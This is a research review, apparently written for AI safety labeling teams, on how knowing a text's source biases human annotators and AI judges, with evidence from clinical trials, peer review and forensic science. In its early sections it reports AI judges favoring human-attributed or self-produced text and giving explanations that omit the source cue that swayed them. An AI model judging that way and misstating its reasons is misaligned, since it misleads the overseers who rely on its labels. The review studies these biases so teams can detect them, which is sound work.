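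Swapping names moved votes by up to 50 percentage points but moved scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but this gives some support to the idea that source cues bias judges more when they pick a winner than when they score one text at a time. The study covered only ten titles and had no significance tests, so the exact figures may not hold for other posts.

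### Explanations that leave out the source

Teams often ask an AI judge to explain its verdict, and they might hope to catch source bias in the explanations. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The prompt included a sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", and the researchers swapped these sentences between the two texts.

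Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were reversed. GPT-4o's figures were 78% and 62%. For everyday answers, the shifts were only four and six points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. GPT-4o also favored the answer with the later date. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when the prompt dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed.

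None of the explanations mentioned the stated source or the date. The judges cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead, partly because they were asked why the chosen response was better, which is a question about the text. In Germani and Spitale's examples, Deepseek's explanations did discuss the author's nationality. Explanations that mention the source are therefore useful evidence of a problem, but leaving it out is no evidence that the verdict was fair.

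*The human-authorship halo* goes further by comparing what the same judge wrote about the same two passages under opposite attributions. The human passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and language models wrote the other versions. In 5,846 such comparisons, the judges switched their choice 32.5% of the time. When a judge discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule under both attributions, its argument switched to favoring the other passage 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. In an exercise that banned the letter "e", one judge chose GPT-4's version, which used the letter nine times, and praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative".

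### People and models on the same task

The same study gave its literary task to both people and models. Reversing the attributions moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and those of thirteen models by 34.3. The models chose the AI passage 29.8% of the time under true attributions and 64.1% when told that a human had written it. All thirteen shifted more than people did, by widely varying amounts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted the most. The models also shifted when the passages were marked only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's name doesn't explain the effect.

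Sun and colleagues found a smaller effect on trust in health answers. Forty people, nearly all without medical training, each rated twelve answers on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.80 for answers attributed to humans and 3.67 for those attributed to AI. All eight models in the study also gave higher ratings to answers attributed to humans, and most of those differences were statistically significant. The researchers tested whether people's and models' ratings shifted in the same direction, but did not test whose shifted more.

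*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that a comment's stated source affected people's ratings much more than models' ratings. The researchers asked 505 people online to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalization. Each person was given the same stated source, or none, for all 32 comments. On a five-point scale, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 when people thought a human had written them, 2.53 when they thought an AI had, and 2.40 with no source. Ratings of the sound comments hardly changed. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two stated sources.

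The people in these two studies may have read less carefully when they thought the author was human. Nahar and colleagues' participants finished about three minutes sooner when the comments were attributed to a human, with or without AI assistance. Sun and colleagues' eye-tracking study found that people looked at the answer itself more often when it was attributed to AI. If people do read less carefully when a human is named as the author, naming one is risky even when the attribution is true, because annotators may miss flaws they would otherwise catch.

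It isn't clear why the stated source moved models more than people on literary style and less on logic. Better models can't fully explain this, because the same models behaved differently in different studies. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated health answers as more trustworthy when they were attributed to a human, but were steady on fallacies. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also steady on fallacies, but moved by 22 points on Marioriyad and colleagues' stories. The question being asked seems to matter, since who wrote a health answer is arguably relevant to whether to trust it but has no bearing on whether an argument is valid.

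Judges may also rely more on the stated source when they find a task harder. In the exercise without the letter "e", models chose GPT-4's failed attempt 29% of the time when it was correctly attributed and 64% of the time when told a human wrote it. People chose it less often when told it was human, 18% of the time instead of 39%. Each figure is based on fewer than forty judgments. Language models are known to be bad at tasks involving individual letters, while people can simply look for an "e". Fallacies are hard for people, and even experts often disagree about them. Difficulty would therefore fit both results, but none of these studies varied it to test this.

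None of these studies tested safety labeling under a developer's rubric, and the people in them were not trained annotators. A team therefore can't assume that its AI judge will be more or less biased than its annotators, and has to run the swap test on its own question to find out.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favor its own model's output. Its size is easy to overstate, because a judge that ranks its own answers first may be doing so because they are better.

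Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models select sentences rather than write them, so that a judge couldn't favor its own phrasing. They asked each model thirty times to choose the twenty most useful sentences from a list of 200, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

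With no source shown, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted statistically for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, which left a self-preference of 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

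That estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With them included, it was 0.18 and statistically significant. A further analysis kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them. It found no significant self-preference on average but large differences between judges, so some may favor their own selections while others mark them down.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher for "your own", whether or not the label was true. Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores for "your own" and lower scores for "another", while others did only one of these. With research proposals, the "your own" label also raised overall scores, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

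Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that self-preference survives blinding when judges read ordinary prose. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared different judges' ranks for the same answer:

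self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the others rank the answer fourth and its own model ranks it second, the self-preference is two places. Claude Opus 5 had a self-preference of only about one place, even though it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors, because the other judges also ranked those answers highly. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places across all eight judges (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26) and ranged from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring rubric made little difference.

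When the researchers showed the models' names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference, and may have slightly increased it.

This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding that the words "your own" raise scores, but a model's name is a different cue. A judge may be unable to identify its own version, and the name's reputation may also affect its judgment, as Gemini's votes against posts under its own name suggest. In Germani and Spitale's study, three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to themselves by name. A team that hides names but asks a model to check "your previous answer" may be leaving the more harmful cue in place.

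### Does the content carry the preference?

In the medical study, the judges saw no names and the answers came in random order, so the preference must have come from something in the answers. Writing style may be the cause, since Chae and colleagues found that self-preference disappeared when style did, but this inference combines two separate studies. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* gives some indirect support. It found that five AI judges reacted far more to formatting than to the order of the answers, and that most preferred formatted text to plain prose. A judge that prefers the kind of formatting its own model produces would favor that model's answers without recognizing them.

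But the sentence-selection task removed the claims, evidence and reasoning along with the style. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it as an author and reward that recommendation as a judge, even if someone has reworded the answer. Ansari and colleagues can't separate this effect from style either, and they mention both shared style and preferred kinds of evidence as possible causes. Length doesn't settle what causes self-preference. Judges generally ranked longer answers higher, but self-preference was weaker on a model's unusually long answers and stronger on its unusually long conversations with simulated patients.

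The two studies also differ in format, since one asked for scores for a single selection and the other for a ranking of eight answers. Self-preference is also stronger in some kinds of prose than in others. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges only slightly favored stories from their own model family.

Chae and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether writing style causes self-preference. Another model rewrote the research proposals in a uniform style, and the true author then made no difference, but the researchers had paired proposals that the judge had already scored about equally when blind. That pairing made sense for studying the effect of the words "your own", but it would have hidden most of any self-preference that survived the rewriting. A better test would rewrite the medical answers in one style, check that the medical content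 hadn't changed, and have the same eight judges rank them again. If self-preference fell to near zero, style would be the likely cause.

It is also unclear which judges are closer to the truth. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their comparison with doctors' rankings, so their measure shows that a judge disagrees with the other judges about its own answers, not that the judge is wrong.

### Combining human and AI labels

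Many teams use both annotators and AI judges, and they need to give both the same information about where a case came from. If annotators work blind while the AI judge's prompt names the developer, their labels could differ because of the name rather than because they judge the case differently. Showing the source to both doesn't solve the problem, because their labels could then agree partly through a shared bias. People and models both trusted health answers more when the answers were presented as human-written. A team also can't measure the bias in its annotators and subtract the same amount from its AI judge's labels, because the two can react very differently.

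Self-preference matters most when an AI judge decides which items people see. Suppose a model from the same family as the chatbot screens its replies and sends only the doubtful ones to annotators. If the model is lenient and marks the reply about stopping tablets "acceptable", no annotator will see that reply, so blinding the annotators won't help. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families, which makes sense because judges favored answers from their own family by 1.27 places. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports Google's warning that AI judges may give higher scores to related models. But a mixed panel won't remove a bias that all its members share. All thirteen models in the literary study favored the passage attributed to a human, so the team would still have to hide the source from the panel.

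Spitale goes further in the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, calling language models "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the same four models were fairly consistent when they saw no source, and people can be swayed by a source too. It does support leaving the source out of the prompt by default, and using a judge from neither family when comparing answers from two rival model families.

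## What has hiding the source achieved in clinical trials and peer review?

For decades, medical researchers and journal editors have hidden the source of what people judge, and some have compared the results with judgments made by people who knew the source. More of the evidence comes from medicine. In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual care, and a person called the outcome assessor then judges how each patient has done.

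Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed 258 trials from four leading medical journals. The person assessing the outcome was sometimes the patient, sometimes a doctor or carer treating the patient, and sometimes an independent assessor with no other role in the patient's care. An annotator is most like the independent assessor, since annotators usually didn't help build the chatbot or talk to the user.

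Some trial outcomes, such as death or a blood pressure reading from a machine, require almost no judgment from the assessor, while others require a lot. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, graded outcomes by how much they depend on the assessor's judgment, with heart rate at the low end, infection of a surgical wound in the middle and a score on a depression scale at the high end. Two careful people can interview the same depressed patient and give different scores, so their hopes or expectations can influence the result. Subjective outcomes are therefore the closest thing in medicine to a label like "harmful", although assessors who disagree about whether a wound has healed are disagreeing about a fact, while annotators may be disagreeing about values.

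### How to read a ratio of odds ratios

Most of the evidence comes as a ratio of odds ratios, which is easiest to explain with invented numbers. Suppose 100 patients with leg ulcers get a new dressing and 100 get the old one. A blinded assessor finds that 40 ulcers haven't healed under the new dressing and 50 haven't healed under the old one. The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes, so they are 40/60 (0.67) for the new dressing and 50/50 (1) for the old. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.67, and any odds ratio below 1 favors the new dressing.

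A second assessor, who knows which patients got which dressing, finds 30 failures under the new one and 50 under the old. The odds ratio is now 30/70 divided by 1, or 0.43, and the new dressing looks better than it did before. To measure the difference, researchers divide the unblinded result by the blinded one:

ratio of odds ratios = 0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64

A ratio of 1 means that the two assessors found the same benefit. A ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessor made the new treatment look better, and a ratio above 1 means that the unblinded assessor made it look worse. In the example, ten changed verdicts out of 200 were enough to produce a ratio of 0.64. Researchers usually describe that ratio as a 36% exaggeration, which can be misread to mean that the assessor got a third of the patients wrong.

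### The same patients, judged both ways

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials with usable results in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. The trials covered 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes were subjective, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. The average ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, where a value below 1 means that unblinded assessors reported a more favourable treatment effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the average exaggeration could be large or very small. Ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded ones in 15 of the 21 trials.

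The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups, 35% fewer among patients on the new treatment and 18% fewer among the comparison patients. They seem to have been lenient to both groups, and more lenient to the one on the new treatment. Equal leniency does little damage in a trial, because a trial measures the difference between the groups. It matters more in annotation, where a team checking whether fewer than 1% of a model's replies are harmful needs an accurate rate. Comparing two models wouldn't reveal that annotators had been lenient to both.

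High agreement didn't rule out bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. Across the trials, reversing the verdicts on about 3% of patients was typically enough to remove the bias. One much-cited trial tested plasma exchange, a way of filtering the blood, as a treatment for multiple sclerosis. Only the unblinded neurologists' assessments showed a significant effect. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that changing the verdicts on two of the trial's 140 patients would cancel out the difference between the two sets of assessors. Changing a few labels could similarly reverse the result of a close safety comparison between two models.

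A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014), covers outcomes measured as the time until something happens, such as a broken bone healing. These trials report hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in the two groups, and the ratio of unblinded to blinded results is read as before. In seven of the eleven trials that could be analyzed, that ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), a 27% exaggeration. In the other four, it was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), which means that unblinded assessors probably favored the comparison treatment. All eleven together gave 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which is compatible with no bias.

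The four odd trials all concerned an eye infection and compared taking a drug by mouth with receiving it through a drip. The assessors presumably expected the drip to work better, though it seems nobody asked them. If so, they favored the treatment they believed in, as assessors usually do, but in these trials it wasn't the new one. Pooling the two kinds of trial nearly cancels out the bias in the average, much as averaging the labels in a swap test could hide the effect of political allegiance.

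When assessors rate something on a scale, such as the severity of symptoms, those who aren't blinded exaggerate the benefit by about a quarter of the scale's usual spread. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) lists the same research group's result as −0.23 standard deviations (−0.40 to −0.06), where a negative number means that unblinded assessors saw more benefit. That is close to the 0.26 by which readers in Festor and colleagues' second experiment marked down advice attributed to AI. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it suggests that experienced assessors aren't obviously less suggestible than people recruited online.

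The direction of the bias is hard to predict for annotators too. Staff who hope their new model is safe may pass borderline replies, while testers rewarded for finding failures may reject them. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor because no one can safely predict the size or direction of the bias in a single trial. For the same reason, a team that has measured a bias in one project cannot safely subtract it from the labels in the next.

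A weakness of these comparisons is that the two assessors often differed in more than what they knew. The unblinded one might be a doctor who examined the wound, and the blinded one a nurse who saw a photograph of it a week later. Hróbjartsson's group checked for five such differences and found at least one in each of the 21 trials, although the results didn't clearly depend on them. A swap test on annotators avoids this problem because only the stated source changes.

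### Different trials, and no clear bias

MetaBLIND, the largest study to separate the effect of blinding assessors from that of blinding patients or doctors, found no average effect from blinding assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling blinded and unblinded trials on the same medical question. They compared the two kinds of trial within each meta-analysis and averaged the differences. For assessors of subjective outcomes, they had 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses, and the average ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian equivalent of a confidence interval, ran from 0.86 to 1.18.

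More subjective outcomes didn't show more exaggeration. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of the expected order, though the intervals are wide enough that the order may be due to chance. The result surprised the researchers, who still recommend blinding until somebody has repeated the study.

MetaBLIND and Hróbjartsson's reviews can disagree because they compare different things. In the reviews, a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. MetaBLIND compared one group of trials with another, and trials that differ in blinding tend to differ in other ways. For example, the trials that blinded their assessors were also better at preventing doctors from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get. That difference should have made the unblinded trials look more biased, so it can't explain why MetaBLIND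 found no effect of blinding.

Other differences between blinded and unblinded trials could hide a real bias. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may be closer to everyday practice, with a wider mix of patients and less control over whether they take their medicine, and that treatments may therefore do less good in them. If unblinded assessment multiplied the odds ratio by 0.85 and the looser conditions multiplied it by 1.18, the product would be 1.00 and the bias would not show. Nobody knows whether the two effects are that closely matched.

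Misclassified trials would also shrink the difference. The researchers often had to infer from a published article who had been blinded, and they assumed that a placebo trial described as "double blind" had blinded its assessors unless the article indicated otherwise. Researchers use that phrase for many different arrangements, so some trials were probably in the wrong group. In others, blinded assessors may have worked out which treatment patients had received.

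Comparing different trials can also produce an effect that has little to do with assessors. Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, analyzed 2,443 trials and found that trials with absent or unclear blinding exaggerated benefits by 13% (ratio 0.87, 0.80 to 0.93). But the bias wasn't consistently different for subjective outcomes and for deaths. An assessor's hopes can't affect whether a patient died, so some of that 13% must have another cause. The measure of blinding covered patients and medical staff as well as assessors, and doctors who know the treatment may care for the two groups differently. The trials without clear blinding may also have had other flaws.

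The same-patient comparisons deserve more weight here because they test whether knowing the source changes a person's judgment of the same thing, which is what matters for annotation. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. They pooled three collections of same-patient comparisons, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which they rate as moderately certain. They rate the evidence from comparisons between trials as low in certainty, and very low for the only estimate that adjusts for other differences, which comes from MetaBLIND.

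A 14% exaggeration is much smaller than 36% and lies right at the edge of MetaBLIND's interval, so the two kinds of evidence conflict less than it first appears. Knowing the treatment probably does bias assessors of subjective outcomes, usually by a modest amount and occasionally by a lot. MetaBLIND is decent evidence that a 36% exaggeration isn't normal across medicine, but much weaker evidence that blinding makes no difference.

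### Tumors on a scan

Cancer trials in which the same patients were assessed with and without knowledge of their treatment showed very little bias. In many cancer trials, local doctors know which drug each patient is getting when they decide from scans whether a tumor has grown. Regulators recommend that central reviewers who don't know the treatment check those decisions. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two sets of decisions. Across 92 trial reports, local doctors exaggerated the drugs' effect on the time until the cancer progressed by 5% (ratio 0.95, range 0.91 to 0.98). Across 74 reports on whether the tumor had responded to treatment, the ratio was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09).

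Differences between trials can't explain the small effect. It may be small because assessors in cancer trials typically follow published criteria, the best known being RECIST, that define how much a tumor must grow or shrink for the change to count. These criteria are the closest thing in this literature to an annotation rubric, and a detailed rubric could well protect labels in the same way. But nobody varied the criteria to test this, and measuring a tumor is more mechanical than deciding whether a chatbot was too encouraging.

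The comparison may also understate the local doctors' bias. Funada and colleagues could confirm in only 63% of the reports that the central reviewers were blinded. Many trials that used both kinds of assessor published results from only one. Both sets of results appeared in 62% of the reports for progression and 54% for tumor response. If companies were less willing to publish both sets when the results disagreed, the true bias is larger than 5%.

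### Blinding the assessor when nobody else is blinded

Patients and therapists know when psychotherapy is being given, but the person who later scores the patient's symptoms doesn't have to. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials, found that 44 had blinded their assessors. Blinding was much rarer in the general medical journals. Of 125 trials that weren't fully blinded and needed someone to assess the outcome, Kahan and colleagues found that only 33 reported blinding that person. Among these trials, 71% of those with independent assessors reported blinding them, compared with 24% of those that relied on the patient's own doctor or carer.

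This is an argument for annotation teams to separate building a chatbot from labeling its replies. An engineer who has spent a month on the "warm" version can't forget what its replies look like, but someone else can label them without knowing which version wrote them. The rest of the team doesn't need to be blinded.

Clinical trials can show that hiding an irrelevant fact is worthwhile, but they provide little evidence about which facts are irrelevant. An assessor can judge whether a wound has closed without knowing which treatment the patient received, so hiding the treatment removes nothing the assessor needs. The record in the medication case is more mixed, because it includes the user's epilepsy, which is relevant to the judgment, as well as the test arm.

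### Authors' names in peer review

Peer review is closer to annotation than clinical trials are, because the reviewer judges a text and no measurement settles how good it is. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who is reviewing it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is.

*Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an early large experiment at a computer science conference. Each of 500 submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favorable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers from famous authors or top universities, and by 2.1 for papers from top companies.

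Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) argue in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the statistical test used in this experiment can indicate bias where there is none. One of their concerns is that reviewers said which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see authors' names may have chosen differently. The two groups might then have differed in more than whether they could see the names. Annotation teams can avoid this by assigning items at random instead of letting annotators pick from a queue.

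Favoring a well-known author also may not always be a bias. A reviewer can't rerun a paper's experiments, and the author's record is some evidence that the results are sound. An annotator can see the whole reply and so needs that kind of evidence less, although it could matter when the reply contains medical claims that the annotator can't check.

*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions at an ecology journal* (Fox, Meyer and Aimé, 2023) reports a randomized trial at *Functional Ecology*, which sent some submissions to reviewers with the authors' names and others without. Hiding the names reduced the advantage that authors from richer countries had. It had no detectable effect on how women fared compared with men.

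A journal that had tested only for gender bias, often the first kind people think of, might have concluded that names were harmless. Similarly, a team that shows annotators a user's name, age and country should be wary of testing only one of these and assuming the others are harmless. The finding also may not carry over to annotation. Reviewers in ecology may have had no gender bias to remove, or their bias may have worked through something other than the name, such as the paper's topic. And annotators judge what is said to a user far more often than what the user wrote.

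### How often do reviewers guess the author?

Removing an author's name from a paper doesn't always conceal who wrote it. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, reports a randomized experiment at the *American Economic Review* in which nearly half of the blinded reviewers could name the author. Economists often circulate drafts and present them at seminars long before submitting them to a journal, which probably made the authors easier to identify.

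The rate of correct guesses was much lower at three software conferences in 2016. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers to guess who had written the papers they were reviewing. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess, depending on the conference. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic were more likely to guess, but no more likely to be right.

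Blinding that fails for a quarter of judgments still protects the rest, so these figures are no reason to give up on it. However, they count only correct guesses, and a reviewer who wrongly attributes a paper to a famous laboratory may treat it just as kindly as one who guesses correctly, because people are swayed by the source they believe in. The figures also count lucky guesses as knowledge, a problem that statisticians have tried to solve with blinding indices.

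Annotators' guesses could easily be more accurate than reviewers'. An annotator comparing two models would be right half the time by chance, while a reviewer has thousands of possible authors to choose from. Annotators may also read hundreds of replies by the same model in a week and learn its habits, whereas reviewers see few papers by any one author. A team that has only deleted the model's name therefore shouldn't be reassured by the low rates from software conferences.

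### Two panels, two lists

Pleskac and colleagues (2025) had 530 conference submissions reviewed both with and without the authors' names. The two systems agreed on 40% of the top-rated work. Two panels that work in exactly the same way would also pick different papers, so we can't tell from this overlap alone how much hiding the names changed the selection.

In 2014 the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS measured how much reviewing decisions vary by giving 166 submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the authors' names. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted a little over 40%. The conference that Pleskac and colleagues studied covers a different subject and may have accepted a different share of papers, which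 affects the overlap. Still, ordinary disagreement between reviewers could account for most of what they saw.

An annotation team can make the same mistake. If it relabels a batch of replies with the model's name hidden and 20% of the labels change, it doesn't yet know whether hiding the name caused any of the changes. To find out, it also needs annotators to label a batch twice under the same conditions. If 18% of those labels change too, hiding the name accounts for very few of the changes in individual labels.

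The name can still do harm, because averaging many ratings reduces noise but not a bias that all the annotators share. Suppose that annotators' severity ratings of a reply differ by about one point (a standard deviation of 1), and that seeing the developer's name adds a quarter of a point to every rating. In a single rating, the bias is small compared with the noise. But the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent ratings. With 16 ratings, it is 1/√16, or a quarter of a point, which is as large as the bias. With 10,000, it is a hundredth of a point, while the bias is still a quarter. Teams that compare models over thousands of replies can therefore average away most of the disagreement, but not the effect of the name.

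Blinding also can't make a poor judgment good. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014 and the number of citations those papers later received. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but these reviewers weren't shown the authors' names and still couldn't predict which accepted papers other researchers would use. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't know the danger of stopping epilepsy tablets may call the chatbot's reply "acceptable" whether or not the developer's name is on the screen. Medical training or a better rubric would help that annotator more than blinding.

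## How do forensic laboratories decide what an examiner may see?

Forensic examiners may need more background than the assessors in a clinical trial. They compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, a bullet or DNA, with a reference sample from a known person or gun, and judge whether the two have the same source. Sometimes they can't read the trace properly without knowing where it came from. A fingerprint from the curved neck of a bottle may look distorted, and an examiner who doesn't know about the curve may mistake the distortion for a difference between two fingers. A shoe that the police collect six months after a burglary has six more months of wear than it had when it left the print. A signature may look odd because the writer was drunk.

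Laboratories therefore can't hide everything, but telling examiners too much is also dangerous. FBI examiners once wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first studying each one alone. Their colleagues who checked the result already knew what it was. An official review concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects, contributed to the mistake.

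### The test of task-relevance

*Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a 2015 statement by the National Commission on Forensic Science, gives the standard rule for separating useful facts from dangerous ones. The Commission, which advised the US Department of Justice, called information task-relevant if an examiner needs it to reach a conclusion about the question asked by correctly applying an accepted method to the assigned physical evidence. All other information is task-irrelevant, even if it is true and would help someone else decide the case.

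The Commission's main examples concern an examiner who has to decide whether a suspect left a fingerprint. The surface the print came from is relevant because it affects how the print looks, but the suspect's criminal record has no bearing on the ridges of a finger. A confession is a less obvious case, since it is evidence that the print belongs to the suspect. The Commission still rejected it, because anyone could draw that conclusion without looking at the print or having any skill in comparing fingerprints. It rejected DNA evidence against the suspect for the same reason, along with a colleague's finding that the suspect had touched something else at the scene.

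The same fact can be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another. A witness's account may help an investigator choose which objects to test and help lawyers make sense of the results, but it shouldn't influence the comparison itself. Relevance also depends on the question the analyst has to answer. An analyst working out how a bloodstain was made may need to know where the blood was found.

The Commission also gave a formal version of the test. Let P be the proposition that the suspect left the print, NP the proposition that somebody else did, and E the features that the examiner can see in the two prints. The examiner has to consider p(E|P), the probability of seeing those features if the suspect left the print, and p(E|NP), the probability of seeing them if somebody else did. Information is task-relevant only if it could help the examiner to evaluate one of these probabilities. Thompson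 (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, expresses this as a condition on a piece of contextual information, CI. In the Commission's letters, CI is task-relevant if:

p(E|P, CI) ≠ p(E|P) or p(E|NP, CI) ≠ p(E|NP)

The surface a print was left on is task-relevant because it can change how strongly the print's features point to the suspect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a print from a crime scene closely resembles the suspect's, except that one ridge is out of place. Perhaps 1% of prints from the suspect's own finger would show a mismatch like that on flat glass, and 20% would on the neck of a bottle. Suppose also that only 0.01% of other people's fingers would produce such a close resemblance on either surface. On flat glass, the features are then 100 times as probable if the suspect left the print as if somebody else did, and on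 the bottle they are 2,000 times as probable.

A confession changes neither probability. If the finger is the suspect's, the print will look the same whether or not the suspect has confessed. Bayes' rule keeps the two kinds of information apart:

odds that the suspect left the print = [p(E|P) / p(E|NP)] × odds before the comparison

The surface affects the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio in brackets, while the confession affects the odds before the comparison. The examiner is responsible only for the likelihood ratio and leaves the rest to the police, the lawyers and the jury. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) report in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* that forensic scientists now widely regard this test as the gold standard. It is easiest to apply when everyone agrees on what the evidence is and what question it should be used to answer. People may not agree on these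 for a label like "harmful".

### How much do irrelevant facts sway examiners?

In the best-known experiment, from 2006, Itiel Dror and David Charlton gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had already judged. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, report that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

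The experiment involved only six examiners, and the 17% amounts to four of 24 judgments. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, two or three of the 24 judgments would have changed anyway. The two studies used different prints, so the comparison is rough, but the experiment on its own is weak evidence.

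Stewart and Kukucka also describe a study of a DNA mixture, a sample containing DNA from more than one person, from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain, and they concluded that another suspect could have contributed to the sample. Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while 12 excluded the suspect and four called the result inconclusive. The difference is striking, but nobody had randomly assigned analysts to hear about the plea bargain. The 17 analysts also disagreed among themselves, so the original analysts may have read a difficult sample differently for other reasons.

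The case for contextual bias is stronger when the studies are taken together. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review that found an influence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. The problem is therefore widespread, but the count doesn't measure how large it is. Some of the participants also weren't working examiners. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list evidence that an alibi affects experts' fingerprint comparisons, but their evidence that a confession affects handwriting comparison comes from novices.

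Context seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. Stewart and Kukucka cite stronger effects when fingerprints are difficult, bite marks are distorted, or polygraph charts are inconclusive. If annotators respond to context as forensic examiners do, it would affect their judgments of borderline replies most.

The order of search results can also bias examiners. When they search a database for a fingerprint, the software lists the most similar prints, ranked by similarity. In one experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers secretly shuffled the list. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

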